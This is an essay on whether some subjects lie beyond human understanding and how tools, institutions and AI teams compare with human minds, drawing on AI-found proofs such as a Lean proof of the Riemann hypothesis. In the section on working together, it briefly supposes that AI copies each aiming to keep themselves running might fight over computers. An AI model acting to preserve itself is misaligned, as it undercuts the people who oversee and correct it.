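Some language models already specialize internally to a degree. Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only a tenth of them for each piece of text, and part of the network learns to choose which ones. Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of such designs as an admission that specialists win. They also concede that a machine that handles both protein folding and laundry might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization". This removes most of their disagreement with Bostrom, because a mind with separate modules for proteins and laundry fits both his description and theirs.

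A general system can also use external programs. It doesn't have to learn chess if it can run Stockfish, and it can use AlphaFold as a biologist would. It can also help build the specialists it needs. When o3 wrote a slow, simple program to check a fast one, it made a small specialist for a single problem. GLM-5.2 supplied the training material for a much larger specialist.

These arrangements avoid interference between tasks, but the modules take up memory and need training, and the system must choose between them correctly. Suppose that on some task the right specialist scores 99, a plain generalist 80 and the wrong specialist 20. A system that picks the right specialist 95 per cent of the time will average about 95. If it picks correctly less than 76 per cent of the time, it would do better to use the generalist. Choosing should be easy when the task is a chess position, and much harder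 when a patient has symptoms that could belong to several fields of medicine.

*Organic lunches* suggests that machines could become better than people at this kind of choice. People can decide to concentrate or to let their minds wander, but they can't turn off a habit of thought that gets in the way. A machine's designers could let it switch its modules on and off or change how they work together. The machine still wouldn't be best at everything, because it would have no specialist for a task that nobody has met before. It would have to start with its general abilities and train a specialist if the task turned out to be worth the effort.

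People also combine general thinking with specialist programs, so the trade-off doesn't obviously put them at a disadvantage to machines. But their thinking isn't connected to those programs as closely as Bostrom had in mind. Vision gives the rest of the mind a finished scene without effort, whereas a biologist has to read AlphaFold's results from a screen. A machine with AlphaFold built in could use the position of every atom in a protein when it takes its next step of reasoning.

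## Whether any subject is beyond human understanding

A biologist can use AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape without knowing how the program arrived at it. As machines make more discoveries, people may often be in this position. Ape ancestry only slows people down if they can always come to understand such discoveries by studying for long enough; otherwise, there are subjects that no person will ever understand.

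### Could a brain learn anything?

LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about this in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis claimed that brains are "approximate Turing Machines", which in theory can learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data. He didn't claim that people have universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from.

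Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied that they weren't confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither ability. They consider it far from obvious that a brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, its memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Only a tiny fraction of possible rules are short enough for a person to learn. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts about a patient. That makes 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to state it is to list every answer. At 10 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's estimate of human throughput, a person would need about 3,500 years to take in the list.

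A designed mind would soon have the same difficulty. With 100 facts, the list would have about 10³⁰ answers, far more than all the world's computers could store. And a list with no pattern contains nothing to understand, since knowing part of it doesn't help anyone predict the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. But the rules of physics or medicine do have patterns, and the argument doesn't show that any of those rules are beyond human understanding.

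Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness. It covers everything computable, but only by allowing as much time and memory as the task needs.

### What universality proves

Universality is the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a simple machine can have this ability. The machine moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Turing modelled it on a clerk doing sums with a pencil. One such machine can imitate any other if its tape begins with a description of the other machine's rules. A person can follow the same rules by hand, so a person with enough paper is universal too.

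David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that has an explanation. A computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including whatever happens inside a cleverer being when it understands something. People could carry out the same computation, so the cleverer being could differ from them only in speed and memory, and they can make up for both with machines. Deutsch thinks that believing in truths beyond human understanding amounts to believing in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation.

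The weak step is the one from carrying out a computation to understanding it. Suppose someone wants to work out by hand how a language model answers a question about proteins. Nemotron-3-Ultra, the general model that NVIDIA trained for programming contests, uses about 55 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter needs roughly one multiplication and one addition:

55 billion × 2 = 110 billion steps

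At ten seconds a step, one token would take a person 1.1 trillion seconds, or about 35,000 years without sleep. An answer of 300 tokens would take more than 10 million years. If all 8.1 billion people shared the work equally, and no step had to wait for another, each would do about 14 steps and they would finish a token in a little over two minutes. But none of them would learn anything about proteins, because they would see only numbers to multiply and add.

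The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand anything. Some critics replied that the man, the book and the paper might together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, Deutsch's claim is about people like the man, who still doesn't understand Chinese himself.

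Universality is also too common to explain what is special about people. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules, is universal, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

So universality supports the claim that people with enough time and equipment can get any answer a computer can. To claim that people can also understand the answer, Deutsch has to assume that they can find an explanation of the computation that fits in a human mind. They often can. For example, people don't have to follow every molecule of air to understand why a balloon expands when it warms up.

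But some things may have no explanation that short. Even the shortest explanation might require a person to consider more parts together than working memory can hold, even with good chunks. Another might be easy to follow at every stage but require 200 years of preparatory study. Someone with a larger working memory or a longer life could understand these explanations, so the obstacle would be one of degree, as Deutsch says, though it would still stop everyone now alive.

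### The case for cognitive closure

The British philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard account of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a subject if it can't form the concepts the subject requires. McGinn points out that a monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't, and a human may be able to understand things that a monkey can't. It would be surprising if humans could understand everything.

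McGinn's main example is consciousness. People know their experiences by introspection, which shows them nothing about neurons. They know about neurons through their senses and instruments, which never show them an experience. McGinn concludes that neither source can supply the concept that would connect the two. He thinks the connection is natural, and he allows that a different kind of mind might understand it. This gives him an answer to Deutsch, since a fact can have a natural explanation that people can't grasp.

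The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but they fail in one that requires turning at prime-numbered junctions, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky argues that inborn structure always sets limits as well as giving abilities, just as the genes that let an embryo grow into a person prevent it from growing into an insect. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any serious theory of the mind implies some limit of this kind, because every mind starts with some fixed means of forming ideas.

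The comparison with rats leaves out language. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that animals can't even understand our questions, let alone answer them. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. As far as anyone knows, no other animal has a language in which it can define a new concept, use that concept to define another, and teach both to its young. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asks why they couldn't understand the ones that would answer McGinn's question.

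This is a good reason to doubt that rats are a guide to human limits, but it doesn't settle whether any subject is beyond human understanding. Someone can understand every sentence of a long argument and still not see why it works. Quantum mechanics may be a partial example. Physicists can state the theory, teach it and use it to predict experiments very accurately, yet a century after its discovery they still disagree about what it implies about the world.

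Closure is also very hard to detect, because a problem that people can never solve looks the same as a difficult one that they have not solved yet. Researchers could get better evidence by testing whether people can learn a subject that a machine has already mastered.

### Learning from superhuman players

Schut, Tomašev, Hassabis and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. They looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

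Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They saw AlphaZero's lines for those positions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study was small. Each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, so a gain of six points means one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up. The choice of concepts matters even more for the question of closure, because the researchers had discarded any that a weaker program couldn't learn. Their results therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many.

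Go provides evidence from many more players. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and over the next few years strong programs became available to everyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program simulated 10,000 game patterns to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

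The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

Players could have raised their scores by memorising the programs' usual openings without knowing why those moves were good. This is hard to rule out because everyone's moves were scored against a program's evaluations. Other changes in training may also have helped, and researchers could not randomly assign some professionals to go without AlphaGo's influence. But an earlier study by Shin and two colleagues, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that players learned when they could examine a program's calculations, but not when they could see only its moves. This suggests that they were also learning some of the reasons for the moves.

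People still play both games worse than the programs do. A player who learns one of AlphaZero's concepts can't search as fast as AlphaZero, so the remaining gap in strength doesn't measure how much of the program's knowledge people are unable to understand.

### Mathematics that people didn't discover

A mathematical proof is a stricter test than a game because it contains everything needed to show that the result is true. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics, calls establishing a result and understanding why it holds "distinct achievements". Establishing a result also has two parts, finding a proof and checking it, which different people or machines can do.

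In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) said that once mathematicians have a correct proof, they still need to explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work, and finally rebuild it in the form that textbooks will use. He expected machines to speed up finding and checking proofs much more than these later stages. In August 2026 he warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain.

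In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it gets bigger. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points in a network. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it, although AI may have helped with the simplifying too. In both cases,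 experts seem to have understood a discovery that people had failed to make for decades.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. It is about the inputs for which the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, which determine how evenly the prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all the zeros that matter here lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He released a four-page note with it, but no paper.

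Checking the proof took about a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran a second, independently written checker on the 1.5 million definitions and results behind them. He could have done this without following the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that such checks show that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof.

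On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. It had the opposite problem, since mathematicians could read it but had no quick way to confirm that it was right. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

Even the person who found the Lean proof didn't fully understand it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 24 November that the outline in his note made no sense to experts, one of whom wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why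 the theorem is true".

Mathematicians immediately began making the proof readable for people, often with more help from AI. Luke Sernau rewrote the Lean code with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Rubinstein wrote a reader's guide with help from three AI systems. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation in ordinary mathematical language.

| Date (2026) | Version | Length | Steps left unproved |
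|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | none |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | 13 hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean proof, compact edition | 113,000 lines, of which 76,000 are code | none |
| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | a short paper | one arithmetic bound |

So far, people have understood mainly the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 parts and sums it up in three steps. First, an estimate limits how large certain sums over the prime numbers can be. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict that estimate, so no zeros lie there. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the left.

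Number theorists know the methods of the last two steps well. The hard part is the estimate, which depends on long chains of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over numbers up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Rubinstein's 13 hypotheses and Holtz's missing bound are all part of this estimate. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared at the end of November and deals with the wider version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves. But even a complete text would be only the start of absorbing the proof.

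### Is the proof too long or too broad for people?

The 17 million lines are a poor measure of how hard the proof is to understand. Fukui reports that in September 2026 Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem more than 13 million lines long. The two papers that completed the human proof in 1995 fit in one journal issue, and specialists have understood them for decades. Lean code is long partly because it spells out steps and background that a trained reader can take for granted.

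Alpöge first said the written version of his proof was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

The range of mathematics in the Riemann proof may be a greater obstacle to understanding it than its length. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on about 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. If the figures are roughly right, few people know enough to follow the whole argument unaided, whereas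 a language model has been trained on the literature of all 12 fields.

Zador thinks people feel they understand something when they have a theory of it small enough to run in their heads. If so, whether anyone can understand this proof depends on whether its central estimate has a short version, and perhaps also on how much there is to learn from the proof. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) judged on 24 November that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contained new ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

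Two months earlier, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had predicted that AI would soon produce proofs so intricate that nobody could understand them in a lifetime. Its reason is that developers reward a model when a proof passes the checker, whether or not anyone can read it. That is a problem with the first version of a proof, but people can ask for another version. After only five days, Sernau's compact edition was about 150 times shorter than Alpöge's.

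Shorter code isn't always clearer, though. Sernau also released an edition meant for reading, which is about four times as long as the compact one. Tao adds that an AI-written explanation can be too smooth. If every step looks equally easy, the text can be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs that show readers where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark.

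### Who has to understand it?

Mathematicians had trouble understanding proofs long before AI wrote any. Fukui describes the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, which no referee read in full. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem. Two leading mathematicians reported a gap in it in 2018, but he rejected their criticism, and a journal published the proof in 2021. Most mathematicians still don't accept it. Experts' failure to understand an argument therefore doesn't prove cognitive closure, since people wrote these arguments.

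The classification also shows that a group of mathematicians can understand a proof that no single member fully understands, because each part has someone who can explain it. Some parts of the Riemann proof don't yet have anyone who can explain them. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the question of what it would mean for mathematicians to know something collectively when none of them has read the proof. Mathematicians can still rely on the Riemann hypothesis in other work, as an engineer relies on a table of steel strengths, and for many purposes that is enough.

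De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof people can't understand still lacks something important. People can, at least in principle, check a proof they understand without trusting anyone. With an unreadable proof, they have to trust the checking software or the people who ran it. The difference is smaller in practice, since hardly anyone checks all the published results they use, and several independent programs that agree may be more reliable than two tired referees. But a mathematician can reasonably trust a result without learning why it is true or what else the same idea might prove.

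Mathematicians seem able to get much further with the Riemann proof. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Two weeks of confusion are therefore very weak evidence that the proof is beyond human understanding. The evidence would be much stronger if the best number theorists still couldn't explain the central estimate after decades of study, even with machines writing introductions at whatever level they asked for.

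People might also fail to understand a subject for reasons that have nothing to do with their brains. *The Wandering Must Continue* warns that if machines find and check proofs, universities and funding bodies may decide they no longer need to pay people to understand those proofs.

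## What tools, writing and institutions add

People have always relied on things they don't understand, from medicines to banks, so one person's understanding doesn't set the limit on what people can do. Several writers use this to argue that human biology matters little.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that comparisons should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They say that AI's effects depend on power, and that nobody has a good way to place species on a single scale of intelligence. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. In a sense, they argue, this makes modern humans "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They see no useful sense in which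 AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) had already made a similar distinction between intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, objects that life on the African savanna never rewarded skills such as predicting elections, so there is no reason to think people are as good at them as any mind could be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they mean the ability of trained people with modern tools, which rises as the tools improve, not the ability of a savanna-dweller.

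That is a fair reply, but their argument still can't show how much brains matter, because it compares ancient and modern people, whose brains hardly differ. If all the runners in a race had identical legs, differences in their times would come from training and shoes, but that wouldn't mean legs are unimportant. Finding out what a different kind of mind would add requires comparing minds that differ.

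Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess is one such case, because a person working with a program is too slow to do much better than accept its moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess, because most don't need long calculations at high speed. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep overall control. *AI is not normal technology* replies that earlier automation is a poor guide if AI can replace human intelligence, because workers who lost jobs to earlier machines could move to work that still needed a human mind.

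New tools also add little until institutions change to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

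### How a group becomes cleverer than its members

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people improve over generations until nobody could invent it alone. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) calls a society that builds up such knowledge a "collective brain". It points out that people spread from Africa to rainforests, deserts and frozen tundra in about 50,000 years, mostly by developing new tools and ways of living. Explorers with brains as large as the locals' have often died in such places because they lacked the local knowledge.

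Muthukrishna and Henrich think inventions come mostly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when a piece of it accidentally touched a hot stove, but he saw the value of this only because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.

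A mathematical model by Henrich explains why the size of a group might matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few may end up better, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. Suppose *N* people are learning, the average learner falls short of the teacher by *α*, and *β* measures how much the results vary. With the distribution Henrich used, the best person's skill changes in each generation by about

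*β* × ln(*N*) − *α*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *β* is 2 and *α* is 10, a group of 1,000 gains 3.8 points per generation and a group of 50 loses 2.2. The group needs about 148 people just to keep the skill it has. Better teaching or written instructions make copying more accurate, which reduces *α*. If *α* falls to 6, about 20 people are enough. In this model, writing can therefore do as much for a small group as a sevenfold increase in its population.

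### Fishing tools and paper planes

The best-known test of this idea compared the fishing equipment that ten Pacific island groups used at the time of early European contact. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, by Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd, reports that islands with small populations had simpler equipment. According to Ridley, in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*, Kline and Boyd counted the working parts of each tool. A stick for prising clams off a reef had one part, and a baited crab trap had 16. Tools in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people, were on average twice as complex as those in Malekula, which had 1,100.

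Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. Yap, which had many trading partners, had 43 kinds of tool, averaging five parts each. The remote Santa Cruz group had almost as many people but only 24 kinds, averaging four parts each.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. In small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and a larger population brings no benefit in simulations where everyone learns this way. Henrich designed the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to lose technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia. But Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that they kept making things that were harder to produce, such as seaworthy bark canoes.

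Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of tool complexity. Only two supported a link with population, while four found that tools became more complex only where the environment was riskier, presumably because people who might run out of food need better equipment. The two supportive studies, including Kline and Boyd's, didn't account for specialisation. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths, who make complicated things because they practise all day, however many people they learned from.

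The effect of population size on tools may depend on how people live. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found it in a study of 40 groups of farmers and herders, in which the larger groups had more tools and more complex ones (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). Among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, risk predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

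Laboratory results also conflict. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had successive groups make paper planes, and the planes improved most in the smaller groups. Muthukrishna and Henrich could answer that group size matters only when a task is hard to learn, and a paper plane is fairly easy. They also accept that too much contact can be harmful because it leads everyone to copy the same few people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites theoretical work in which how a population is connected matters more than its size.

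The critics have weakened the claim that more people automatically means better technology, but they haven't cast doubt on cumulative culture itself. Nobody could build a seaworthy canoe without knowledge that earlier people worked out. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that such knowledge accumulates more readily when people can teach or talk.

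### Is intelligence mostly outside the head?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, took this idea further in an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, is not possible. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet thinks that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation. He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture, and that has been improving itself for a long time. He argues that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits intelligence.

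Culture also improves people's mental abilities. Someone who has learned algebra can solve problems that an equally gifted forager who never learned it could not. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that the average American knows about ten times as many words as someone in a small-scale society, and they think culture helps explain why IQ scores rose so much during the twentieth century.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky examined only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, not the rest of the case for an intelligence explosion. One problem with Chollet's view is that civilisation helps only minds that can use it, and chimpanzees raised among people still don't learn physics.

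Machines can use civilisation's tools and writing too. A language model is trained on far more books than anyone could read, and it can run the same software as an engineer. If laboratories and factories are the main bottleneck, they will slow machines as they slow people. But a machine with expertise in every field could still get more out of the same laboratory than a person who has had time to master only one. Chollet's argument is therefore good evidence that a brain achieves little alone, but weaker evidence that a better mind would achieve little more with the same tools and institutions.

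### The cost of working together

Groups also waste much of their members' effort. If everyone in a group of *n* people has to keep in touch with everyone else, the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

so 10 people have 45 links and 100 people have 4,950. Suppose each pair talks for ten minutes a week. In a group of 10, each person spends an hour and a half talking. In a group of 100, each spends 16.5 hours, and in a group of 1,000 it would take 166.5 of the week's 168 hours.

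Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 495 links instead of 4,950. But a message between members of different teams now has to pass through both leaders, so it takes three tellings. If each telling keeps 80 per cent of the important details, only about half reach the recipient. Much of what people in an organisation know never gets into messages, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a great deal of it is unwritten, which also makes it hard for a machine to learn.

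People in a group also want different things. A salesman on commission may promise features that the engineers can't build, and a manager may hide bad news to protect their chances of promotion. Companies pay for supervision, contracts and audits partly to control such conflicts, and these measures take time that could have gone into the work.

Bostrom thinks machines could avoid this problem. One advantage he lists for digital minds is the ability to make a group of identical copies that share one goal. If that goal were to cure malaria, the copies would have no reason to deceive one another or compete for credit. But if each copy's goal were to keep itself running, they might fight over the same computer.

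### What happens when AI agents form teams

Researchers have tested many teams of AI agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The single agents and the teams had the same maximum number of steps. The table shows the average scores of single agents and of the best and worst kinds of team on two of the task sets.

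| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another looks for news. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide, because it takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately, and used up its budget on messages.

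Teams of agents took 58 to 515 per cent more turns than single agents, depending on how the teams were organised. Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can do far more alone, so they may gain less from teamwork on tasks like these, though they may also be better at working together.

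*Silo-Bench* (2026) splits information among a team of agents and compares the team's success rate with that of one agent that has all of it. Teams of two lost 15 to 49 per cent of the single agent's performance, and teams of 50 lost 80 to 100 per cent on the harder tasks. Agents in larger teams also communicated less, although they needed to communicate more. The comparison favours the single agent, since in real projects there may be too much information for any one agent to take in.

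A closer test of Bostrom's idea uses several copies of one model. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of copies grew. On abstract algebra questions, two copies of Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.78 per cent, four scored 72.55 per cent and eight scored 64.71 per cent. These scores match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, which suggests that the test was short and that the fall from four copies to eight was only four questions. But a similar pattern appeared with another model that used a different method of discussion.

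The agents in these experiments were all working on the same task, and none had a career to protect. Their teams did badly because information got lost or arrived too late. Shared goals would therefore remove conflicts of interest but not poor communication, the other main problem with working in groups. Engineers can improve communication, much as companies do. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a method that limits which agents communicate, and reports a better balance of quality, cost and speed than existing ways of organising teams. Copies that could merge their memories directly, as Bostrom imagines, might avoid most of the communication problem, but these agents had to send messages, as people do.

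### Do people still improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though many people had expected the combination to beat both. MIT Sloan reports that they analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. People generally did better with AI than without it, but where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse. Combinations worked best where the person was better than the AI, and in tasks that involved creating something.

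Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a person working alone gets 80. The person then sees the AI's answers and overrules 15 of them, 5 where the AI was wrong and 10 where it was right. The final score is 90 + 5 − 10 = 85, which is better than the person's own score but worse than the AI's. To improve on the AI's score, the person has to be right more often than wrong when they overrule it, and this gets harder as the AI improves.

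The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed are now old, and a recent medical trial had better results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

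The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but it had no third group of women whose scans only a machine read, so it doesn't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's own readings. Employment figures don't show this either. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models and employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The clinic may need them because they improve the readings, but it may also have more scans to read, or want someone to be responsible for each diagnosis.

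People can be useful even when they are less accurate than an AI, if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because their errors tended to cancel out.

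This advantage shrinks as machines improve. Suppose an AI and two doctors vote on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and each doctor 80 per cent, the majority is right 92.8 per cent of the time, so the doctors help. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 95.4 per cent of the time. Giving the AI's vote enough weight to prevent this loss would mean the doctors never changed the answer. Two doctors of this accuracy stop being useful once the AI's accuracy passes about 94 per cent. More doctors, or doctors who knew something about the patient that the AI didn't, could still improve the result.

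### Whose accomplishment is it?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI. This makes it almost impossible for the AI to do better, because a person who has one can ask it to do anything it is able to do. The comparison is a reasonable way to measure power but a less convincing account of human ability, since someone who hires an architect gets a house without learning architecture.

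One way to judge how much a person contributed to a result is to ask what would change if someone else took their place. An astronomer who chooses where to point a telescope and works out what the image means contributes a great deal. Someone who types a famous conjecture into an AI and receives a proof contributes the choice of problem, and anyone else who typed the same words would probably have received a similar proof. Most cases fall between these, such as when mathematicians simplify and check an argument whose main ideas came from AI.

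Supporters of the collective brain idea could answer that human accomplishments have always come from groups, not from individuals who fully understood them. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* notes that people understand only part of how most things around them work, and think they understand more. Solutions still accumulate because people can copy what works without knowing why it works. On this view, AI only adds members to a group that already knew more than any one of its members.

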